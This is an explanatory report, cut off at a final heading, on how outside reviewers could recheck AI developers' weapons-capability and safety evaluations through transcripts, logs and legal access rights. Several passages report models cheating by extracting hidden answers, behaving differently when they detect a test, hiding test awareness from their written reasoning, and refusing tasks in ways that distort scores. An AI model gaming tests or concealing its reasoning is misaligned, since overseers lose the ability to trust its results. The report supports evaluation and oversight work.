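In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model. The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model crosses that threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop and use a new chemical or biological weapon.

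Some of the evidence came from automated tests, including an RNA modelling and design task run with Dyno Therapeutics, and the rest came from exercises with people. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks using the model, then rated how much it had helped and whether the plans would work. In another exercise, five biologists paired with specialists in AI models had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded their plans.

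To recompute the claim, a reviewer would need nine kinds of record.

| Record | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|
| Task set | Whether the tasks resemble the hard parts of weapons work |
| Exact prompts | Whether unclear instructions held the model back |
| Harness code | Which tools the model had, and whether they worked |
| Model checkpoint and settings | Which saved version of the model took each test, and with which safeguards |
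| Number of attempts | Whether a score is an average or the best of many |
| All transcripts, including discarded runs | Whether the model refused, cheated or met a broken task, and whether the company left out inconvenient runs |
| Scorer code and outputs | Whether the scorer passed wrong answers or failed right ones |
| Human comparison data | Who the 57 people in the RNA task were, and how long they spent on it |
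| Rule linking scores to the conclusion | Which results would have led to a different conclusion |

The checkpoint matters because Anthropic tested more than one saved version of the model. In one section of the system card, it states that it ran all of that section's evaluations on the final version. Two pages later, it explains that several scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered them. The first statement is probably loose wording, but a reviewer with the logs could look up the version used in each run.

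Scores can also change when a company updates its test software. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory virology, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old software and 0.55 under the new, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and both models score far above the experts' average of 0.221 under either version. Still, transcripts from both versions could show whether the scores changed by chance or because the new software handles the models' thinking settings differently.

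The rule linking scores to the conclusion is the hardest record to supply, because it may not exist for CB-2. Anthropic set numerical thresholds for its tests on known weapons, but for CB-2 it pointed to weaknesses people had noticed, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No program can recompute that judgement, but a reviewer could read the sessions and the experts' notes, then ask other experts whether they agree. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors governance records and interviews with staff, which could show how a company weighed conflicting evidence.

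Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the company's scale from 0 to 4, while the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average matters a lot with so few raters. Transcripts might show whether the third expert had asked harder questions or run into refusals.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, used only public evidence and agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But its reviewers suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, but said they could not be certain of the effect without more information. Transcripts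 might show that the model ran out of tokens, but measuring its performance with more tokens would require new runs.

### Records for four types of test

| Type of test | Main records | What a reviewer can redo |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | Transcripts, harness code, scorer code and outputs | Score every attempt again |
| Expert red-teaming | Instructions, session transcripts, finished plans, each expert's ratings and reasons | Have new experts grade the same plans |
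| Trials of whether a model helps people | Group assignments, attendance, results for each person and task, chat logs | Repeat or change the statistical analysis |
| Studies of a model's internals | Prompts, recorded internal states, the code that interprets them | Check the interpretation against the recorded states |

The transcript is the basic record for automated tasks. In one study, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks and collected 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. If half were that long, the set would exceed 30 million words. Reviewers therefore need software to search the transcripts as well as people to read them.

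Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get harmful results from a model to learn what it can do. Its records are harder to interpret because they reflect both the model's ability and the expert's. Anthropic reports that in the crop disease exercise, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. A reviewer with the five plans could have new graders mark them, but could not learn what the generalists would have written without the model, because no team worked without it. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but that is an opinion.

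Studies of a model's internals examine activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers might compare activations from two sets of prompts and build a probe, a program that checks other activations for the same difference. A reviewer could test the probe on the recorded activations, but would need access to the model to test it on new prompts.

### Participant-level evidence from 153 novices

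Among AI safety studies, those that test whether a model helps people perform tasks are most like drug trials. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks, with or without AI. The researchers recorded each person's attendance, survey answers and task results, and kept laboratory notebooks, web-use logs and conversations with the AI models. The staff who assessed the laboratory samples did not know which group had produced them.

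On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, provided that the statistical model's assumptions are right. (The upper end matches that of the main analysis by coincidence.)

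The two results point in different directions mainly because they use different amounts of data. The main outcome records a single yes or no for each participant, and only nine participants got a yes. The later analysis used the results for each task, and assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related and that some participants were more skilled than others. It estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. A developer quoting the 5.2% to reassure people and a critic quoting the 1.4 to worry them would both be reporting the trial accurately, though only the 5.2% comes from the prespecified analysis.

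A reviewer could not have calculated the 1.4 figure from the main result alone. Totals for each task would allow a simpler version, but adjusting for individual skill requires knowing which people succeeded at which tasks.

Participant-level records also let a reviewer test the researchers' choices. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues cut the target for producing a harmless virus to a fifth of the original amount. They explained that participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed. With the measurement from each sample, a reviewer could count successes under both targets.

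The conversations help explain the results. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Some people used almost no tokens while others used up to 1.4 million, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so more skilled users might have got more help. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells.

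Some checks need only a good summary. The researchers tested only whether AI improved people's chances of success, not whether it reduced them. For growing cells, this one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.025 among regular attenders. A two-sided test would double it to about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anyone can calculate this from the published counts, which show that 51 of 64 people succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it.

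### How the records compare with a drug application

| Drug application | Nearest AI record | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | Transcripts | Software writes the transcript, so nobody has to copy figures by hand |
| SDTM datasets | Logs of every message, tool call and result | Different testing tools use different formats |
| ADaM datasets | A score for each attempt, and a note of which attempts count | A program, another AI model or a person may have decided the score |
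| define.xml | Definitions of the log's fields and the scoring rules | No standard dictionary |
| Reviewer's guides | Notes on refusals, broken tasks and other known faults | No standard contents |
| Analysis programs | Scorer and statistics code | The scorer produces the basic results as well as the totals |
| Protocol | Tasks, prompts, harness, tools and budgets | Changing the harness can change what the model is able to do |
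| Statistical analysis plan | Thresholds and number of attempts, fixed in advance | The overall conclusion may still rest on judgement |
| Study report | The relevant part of the system card | One system card covers dozens of tests |
| Drug samples | Access to the exact model tested | A reviewer can repeat the whole test, not just the chemistry |

The parallel with drugs is weakest for tests that are easy to repeat. If an AI developer loses the transcripts of an automated test, it can usually run the test again, as long as it still has the same model and harness. Old records therefore matter less for automated tests than for drug trials. They matter more for AI tests that involve people. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, would take another eight weeks and another 153 novices.

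AI products also change much faster than drugs. The drug on sale should match the one in the trial, but a developer may test several versions of a model and release another. OpenAI (2026) published a system card for GPT-6 Astra in early September, and within four weeks added appendices on two related models and a set of agents built on Astra. Each record therefore has to identify exactly what the developer tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends naming the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, and the limits on tokens, time and attempts.

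A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. Drug trials use placebos to control for patients' expectations, but AI testers have no equally simple remedy. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Even a perfect set of transcripts from a test that the model had recognised could therefore mislead readers about how it behaves in ordinary use.

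No regulator makes AI developers use a common data format, so reviewers who want to compare companies may have to convert the data themselves, as FDA reviewers once did.

### Inspect as a candidate standard

The log format of Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, is probably the strongest existing candidate for recording raw evidence from automated tests. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every task it runs. The log records the model and its settings, the overall results, the number of tokens used and any errors. For each sample, meaning one attempt at one item, it also records the input, output, target answer and score.

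Inspect can also turn logs into tables. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes tables with one row for each evaluation, sample, message or event. The events table roughly corresponds to SDTM and the samples table to ADaM, so a reviewer could trace a result back to the events behind it, much as she would trace a blood pressure reading in a clinical trial.

Suppose a company reports an average score of 0.81 from ten attempts, just above its threshold of 0.80. The reviewer opens the table of samples and confirms the average. She then reads the messages behind the highest score, 0.90, and finds that the scorer gave credit for a step the model had skipped. She rescores the attempt at 0.70, which lowers the average to 0.79. Inspect can recalculate the average automatically and keep the old score, the reviewer's name and her reason for the change.

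Inspect's logs can also help reviewers find discarded runs, because Inspect writes a log even when a run fails and saves each retry to a new file. But a developer could still hand over only the favourable files, so a reviewer would need a list of every run the developer had started.

Some of Inspect's features suit researchers better than regulators. UK AISI explains how to change a log directly and save it, so an editing history that shows no changes does not prove that nobody altered the scores. By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors. Retrying a failed run also executes code named in the log, and UK AISI advises people to do this only with logs they trust, which is awkward for a reviewer whose job is to check the developer.

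Inspect also changes often. UK AISI released version 0.3.285 on 25 October 2026, and a later update fixed a fault that had made some truncated logs look empty. A regulator that adopted Inspect's format would probably have to freeze one version for a year or more to give developers the kind of notice the FDA gives drug companies.

Other organisations already use Inspect, which makes it a more realistic standard. OpenAI notes that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, moved its tests to Inspect. Transluce makes a transcript-analysis tool that can import Inspect logs. However, NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* has different fields and is built around totals. Its example gives one average for 12,000 questions, which a reviewer could not recompute without further records. Inspect is also designed for automated tests, so expert ratings and laboratory notebooks would need a separate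 format.

### Whether to include the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who test models disagree about when developers should hand it over and how much reviewers should trust it.

Apollo Research considers the full text of a model's written reasoning part of the minimum that outside evaluators need, because it can show whether the model misbehaved on purpose or by accident. OpenAI commits more narrowly to sharing this reasoning where evaluators need it to look for deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested, and has given METR and Apollo Research this access since GPT-5.

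A test of GPT-5.5 shows what a model's reasoning can add to its answers. Apollo Research led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, which suggests that it did not underperform on purpose. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, compared with none in the comparison runs. A reviewer who saw only the answers would be reassured, without knowing that the model might have behaved well because it had noticed the test.

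A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time. Probes and other tools that examined its activations found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations as well. It has an interest in the matter, since deeper access would help its own work, and a probe can also be wrong. But the gap is large enough that a reviewer shouldn't assume the model suspected nothing just because its reasoning doesn't mention being tested.

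Models may be getting harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra is substantially harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not consider the problem solved, according to The Next Web (2026).

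On balance, a model's reasoning belongs in the evidence package, but reviewers should use it more to find problems than to rule them out. If a model writes that it will copy the answer from a hidden file and then does so, its reasoning and tool calls support each other. If the reasoning looks innocent, reviewers still have to check what the model did.

### What published reports leave out

Published reports contain far less than the package described here. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a checklist of what developers should publish about automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It includes the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version and human experts' scores.

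Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, fully described elicitation or specified which results would have changed the conclusion.

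Reporting on individual tests was often worse than those totals suggest. For one set of long biology questions, the o3 report at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied. Google's Gemini report did so for at most 5 of 19 criteria on any test. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

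The o3 report shows how much a short description of a test can hide. On VCT, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but without the harder version readers could not tell that the easier one might be masking progress. Transcripts would not have revealed the gap either, because a model that picks one answer leaves no record of how it would have judged the others, so finding the gap required a new run.

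These findings have limits. Reed and colleagues helped write the checklist, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They also chose three relatively detailed reports from spring 2025, and their impression is that reporting has improved over time. The claim about Mythos 5.1 depends largely on red-teaming and trials with human participants, which the checklist does not cover.

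A more detailed report can still contain errors. Six days after publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected its description of one test to say that the test had no token limit, rather than a limit of a million. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, almost three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the test. Neither correction concerned weapons, but readers could not have found the errors from the original reports. A reviewer with the logs could have checked the settings.

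Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, since test questions about weapons can be dangerous and published answers can end up in a later model's training data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if the developer confirms giving them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them.

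## Who can obtain AI evaluation records today

The law requires companies to send the FDA patient-level data with every new drug application. Reviewers of AI models have less dependable access to evidence. They may have a legal power to ask for records, a private contract with the developer, or only a public promise. Several of these arrangements give them easier access to the model than to the records of the developer's own tests.

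| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Access to records of the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Any information needed to check compliance, if the Commission asks |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but companies can use it to comply with the Act | A detailed report and at least five samples from each relevant test, with more on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Whatever a private auditor reasonably needs, while the state gets a redacted report |
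| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | No audit, and probably only summaries |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, but mainly as rules for assessors | Unclear |
| Agreements with government institutes | No | Depends on private terms |
| White House accord | No | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Unclear |

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, the bloc's executive, to go beyond a developer's summary by asking for information or testing the model itself.

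Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires from developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether a developer is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a developer whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

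Article 91 seems to let the Commission request transcripts, scorer code and lists of discarded runs if it needs them to judge whether a developer tested its model properly. But the article does not name any of these records, and a developer could argue that a good summary makes them unnecessary. The drug regulator EMA had a similar power for years, but usually sent companies questions instead of requesting raw data. Outsiders may not find out whether the Commission is doing the same, because Article 91 doesn't require it to publish its requests.

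Article 92 gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to test models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, whether or not that information is sufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API (the interface through which software sends prompts to a model and receives answers) or by other means.

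*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't hold up a test by serving the model slowly. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the Commission is doing. When it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

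These rules suit reruns and independent tests better than reanalysis. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a virus-design test, but leaves out 12 runs in which the model succeeded. With access to the model, the Commission could repeat the test and might see it succeed. To learn that the developer had already seen the model succeed, the Commission would have to request the missing runs under Article 91. An official with an employee's access might find them on the developer's computers, but the regulation covers access to models and does not mention records of past tests.

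If the Commission based a fine on a reanalysis, the developer would have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see most of the documents in the Commission's file and could then challenge the reanalysis. This seems a sensible safeguard, since the celecoxib dispute showed that a government reviewer can miscalculate too.

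### Five samples from each test

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories promise to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report. The full report must contain all the relevant test results and explain how the company scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with people's. Reed and colleagues found gaps in these areas in public reports. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law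 requires it, whereas the public may get a summary.

The company must also include "at least five random sample[s] of inputs and outputs" from each relevant test, plus any transcript that materially affects its understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for "a sufficiently large number" of random samples.

Five transcripts will show a reviewer what a test looked like but are a poor way to find mistakes. If the scorer was wrong in 10% of attempts, five random transcripts would contain no wrong scores 59% of the time (0.9^5). The reviewer would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong score, or 299 if the scorer was wrong in only 1% of attempts.

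A reviewer also cannot recalculate an average from five attempts out of several hundred. In the UK AISI cybersecurity study, the 71 tasks produced 710 transcripts per model. The Code does not make clear whether this set counts as one test or 71, so the minimum could be five transcripts or 355. The company also draws the sample. To be sure the sample is random, the reviewer could ask for a list of every run and pick the runs herself.

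The Code's definition of reproducibility includes the nearest thing to a drug company's data package. A company can show that its results are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough test data, code and details of the software and elicitation methods. But it can instead rely on peer review or a reproduction by an outside team, so the AI Office may never receive these materials.

Companies must keep a detailed description of their tests for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. That rule does not expressly cover the transcripts, so a company might have deleted them by the time the AI Office asked for a larger sample. It would then have to rerun the test.

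The AI Office would also need people to read any records it received. When the Code came out, the experts who led its drafting said the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff.

### Audits in Illinois, New York and California

Among the AI laws of Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois's new law required large developers to have an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026).

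From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they train the largest models and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

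How much this includes depends on what the auditor has to check, which is mainly whether the developer has complied with the law. Compliance largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor could confirm without reading any transcripts that a company ran its weapons tests and compared the scores with its thresholds.

However, the same part of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably argue that she can't judge whether a safety claim is misleading without seeing the evidence for it. The company might reply that the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest scoring mistake would not break the law. No auditor can test these arguments under the law until 2028.

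State officials are entitled to see less than the auditor. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so officials should at least learn whether the auditor looked at transcripts.

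The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format would make companies easier to compare, but nobody could recalculate a score from the summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Skadden, does not require an audit. Illinois's law otherwise broadly follows those of New York and California, so New York officials can probably expect published frameworks and summaries of test results rather than transcripts.

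California added two laws after Skadden's comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text. The law sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

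In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor of SB 813, describes the bill as the first framework of its kind in the country. Rules of this kind could make assessors more trustworthy. It is less clear whether an assessor can demand a developer's test records, and joining a registry would not by itself give her that right.

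### What developers offer voluntarily

UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it relies on developers to let it test their models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

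The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI an early version of a model. Anthropic's outside evaluators used an API that did not store their prompts or the model's answers. This stops the developer from studying the evaluators' tests, but it also leaves only the evaluators with the raw evidence.

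The outside organisations then sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them. This was a useful check by the developer on the reviewers, but it does not show whether either government institute has received the full transcripts of a developer's own tests.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Appointing an external auditor does not determine whether the auditor will read transcripts and recalculate scores or only confirm that the company has the controls it describes.

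Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could be well placed to notice discarded runs, because she might see them before anyone decides what to report. But she would need permission to open the logs, rescore them and publish her disagreements, which a promise to host her does not guarantee.

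### Two scales of access and assurance

"External evaluation" can mean anything from a week of asking a model questions to a study of its weights. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales to make the differences clearer.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) defined three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They considered access to the model separately from information about it, and also looked at how much time evaluators have.

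| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | The developer's assertions about its results |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal values and train it on chosen data | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| AL3 | See and change its internal values in full | Complete test reports and red-teaming transcripts |

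In one example of AL1 information, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not check this by recalculation. At AL2, a reviewer could check whether a confidence interval was plausible given the number of attempts, but would still have to trust the score for each attempt.

Reanalysis becomes possible at AL3. Charnock and colleagues expect full transcripts to help evaluators verify reported results and find incorrect methods or misleading claims. They think AL3 might suit models with a sudden jump in ability, or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test results.

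They also match their levels to three standards in the EU Code, classing AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as "more innovative". This is their reading of the Code, but it suggests that they consider reanalysis by outside evaluators unusual.

A reviewer who wants to rescore old transcripts may not need AL3, which combines the fullest information with the deepest access to the model. She needs only the information, and could do most of the work without sending the model a prompt. A developer that refuses to expose its model's internal values could still share its test logs, so reviewers should negotiate access to information and access to the model separately.

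Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

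The outline of the AAL scale doesn't assign reanalysis to a single level. AAL-2 seems the natural level for it to become routine, because an auditor who recalculates a score relies less on the company's statements. But a company could still share transcripts in an AAL-1 audit.

Reanalysis alone cannot provide the highest level of assurance, AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The auditor would have to know that the transcripts were genuine and that none were missing. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

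### Sharing records securely

Developers have several reasons to resist sharing more. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or carry know-how from one company to a competitor, even unintentionally. Some of the numbers a model produces alongside its answers can reveal details of its design. A transcript from a weapons test might contain dangerous information about a particular pathogen or a way around the model's safeguards. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. But developers can address most of these concerns without withholding the records. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, including document rooms on the company's premises, background checks, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts that give evaluators access only to the files they need.

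For reanalysis, this could mean that the developer puts the complete logs on a computer it controls and lets the reviewer run her own software there. She would log in, read the runs she had chosen and apply her own scorer to all of them. After someone had checked her new scores and notes for hazardous details, she would take them with her. The developer could keep its logs, and she could still find out whether an average of 0.81 should have been 0.79.

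The restrictions have to allow that work. In Illinois, a developer can limit note-taking and copying and require auditors to review materials on its premises. An auditor could probably read a safety policy under those conditions, but could hardly rescore 710 attempts without taking notes.

Charnock and colleagues suggest recording which files an evaluator opens, because this discourages leaks. But the record could also show the developer which results the evaluator doubts and give it time to prepare a defence. When the Commission tests a model, it can have such logging switched off if the integrity and confidentiality of its evaluation require this. Reviewers without that power could ask a third party to hold the record and open it only after a suspected leak.

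More advanced tools may eventually reduce the need for trust. One example is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can process data without showing them to everyone involved. Current versions require all parties to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them widely. This inefficiency matters less for reanalysis, because recalculating scores from stored text usually takes far less computing power than running a large model.

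Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This could be a form of reanalysis if the reviewer designed the analysis and could check how the software reached its answer. A summary might help her decide which transcripts to request, but it could not replace the transcripts.

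## What rereading and rescoring AI test records has found

Outsiders have seldom been able to reread an AI developer's own test records. Most of the evidence comes from organisations that reviewed their own runs or audited public tests. They found models that refused to try, models that cheated and scorers that rejected correct answers. Some of these problems raise a score and others lower it, so nobody can correct a score without checking which problems affected it.

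### How corrections can cross a threshold

Suppose a developer runs a model 200 times on a set of dangerous tasks, and the model succeeds 20 times, a success rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. The whole interval is below the developer's 15% threshold for concern, so the developer reports that the model is safe on this measure.

A reviewer then reads all 200 transcripts. In 30 of the failed runs, a tool had stopped working, so the run was not a fair test of the model. In ten other runs, the model succeeded, but the scorer rejected its answer because of the formatting.

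| What the reviewer does | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the developer's count | 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| Removes the 30 broken runs | 20 of 170 | 11.8% | 7.7–17.5% |
| Adds the ten missed successes | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7–20.6% |
| Does both | 30 of 170 | 17.6% | 12.7–24.1% |

Neither correction alone takes the rate above 15%, but the two together do. The reviewer has shown that the developer had no good basis for saying the model is below the threshold, though she has not proved that the model exceeds it, because the final interval still includes 15%.

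Her choices are also open to dispute. By removing the broken runs, she assumed that the model would have done about as well in them as in the others, much as analysts do when they leave dropouts out of a drug trial. If the tool failed mostly on the hardest tasks, 17.6% is too high.

She also has to read the successes, because a reviewer who reads only the failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score. Suppose the model cheated in eight of the 20 runs that the developer counted as successes. If she treats those eight as failures, the total falls to 22 of 170, or 12.9%, which is below the threshold again.

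### Refusals behind a low score

UK AISI studied 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. In each task, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It could run code, inspect programs and submit any number of guesses until it found the flag, ran out of room for new text or used 2.5 million tokens.

The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then used programs to measure the length of all the transcripts and count the types of message and tool call in them. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had another AI model, GPT-4.1, label the messages in a smaller set of transcripts.

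The worst problem involved a model that UK AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. The model usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, the software marked it as a wrong guess, and the model refused again. B4 used that tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts.

The summary statistic was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, so B4's refusals would have been counted as inability. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had not tried.

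Other models gave up more gradually. Three wrote long messages that declared a task impossible or asked the user for help, and used their tools less as they did so. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the researchers had set it to "high". More reassuringly, the checks found no transcript short enough to suggest a lucky guess or a broken scorer, and very few tool calls that failed because of faulty formatting.

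UK AISI did not establish how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems, though it thought B4 might have done much better. The transcripts could show that B4's score was unreliable, but not what B4 would have scored if it had tried. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

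| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the problem without cheating. But counting it as success assumes that finding a hidden answer takes the same skill as solving the problem.

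Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Because METR had so little data on long tasks, the upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. So an outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's results even though it had a full set of its own transcripts.

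Rescoring had mattered for an earlier model too. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers of the runs then found that some of the successes came from cheating. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Faulty tests in two coding benchmarks

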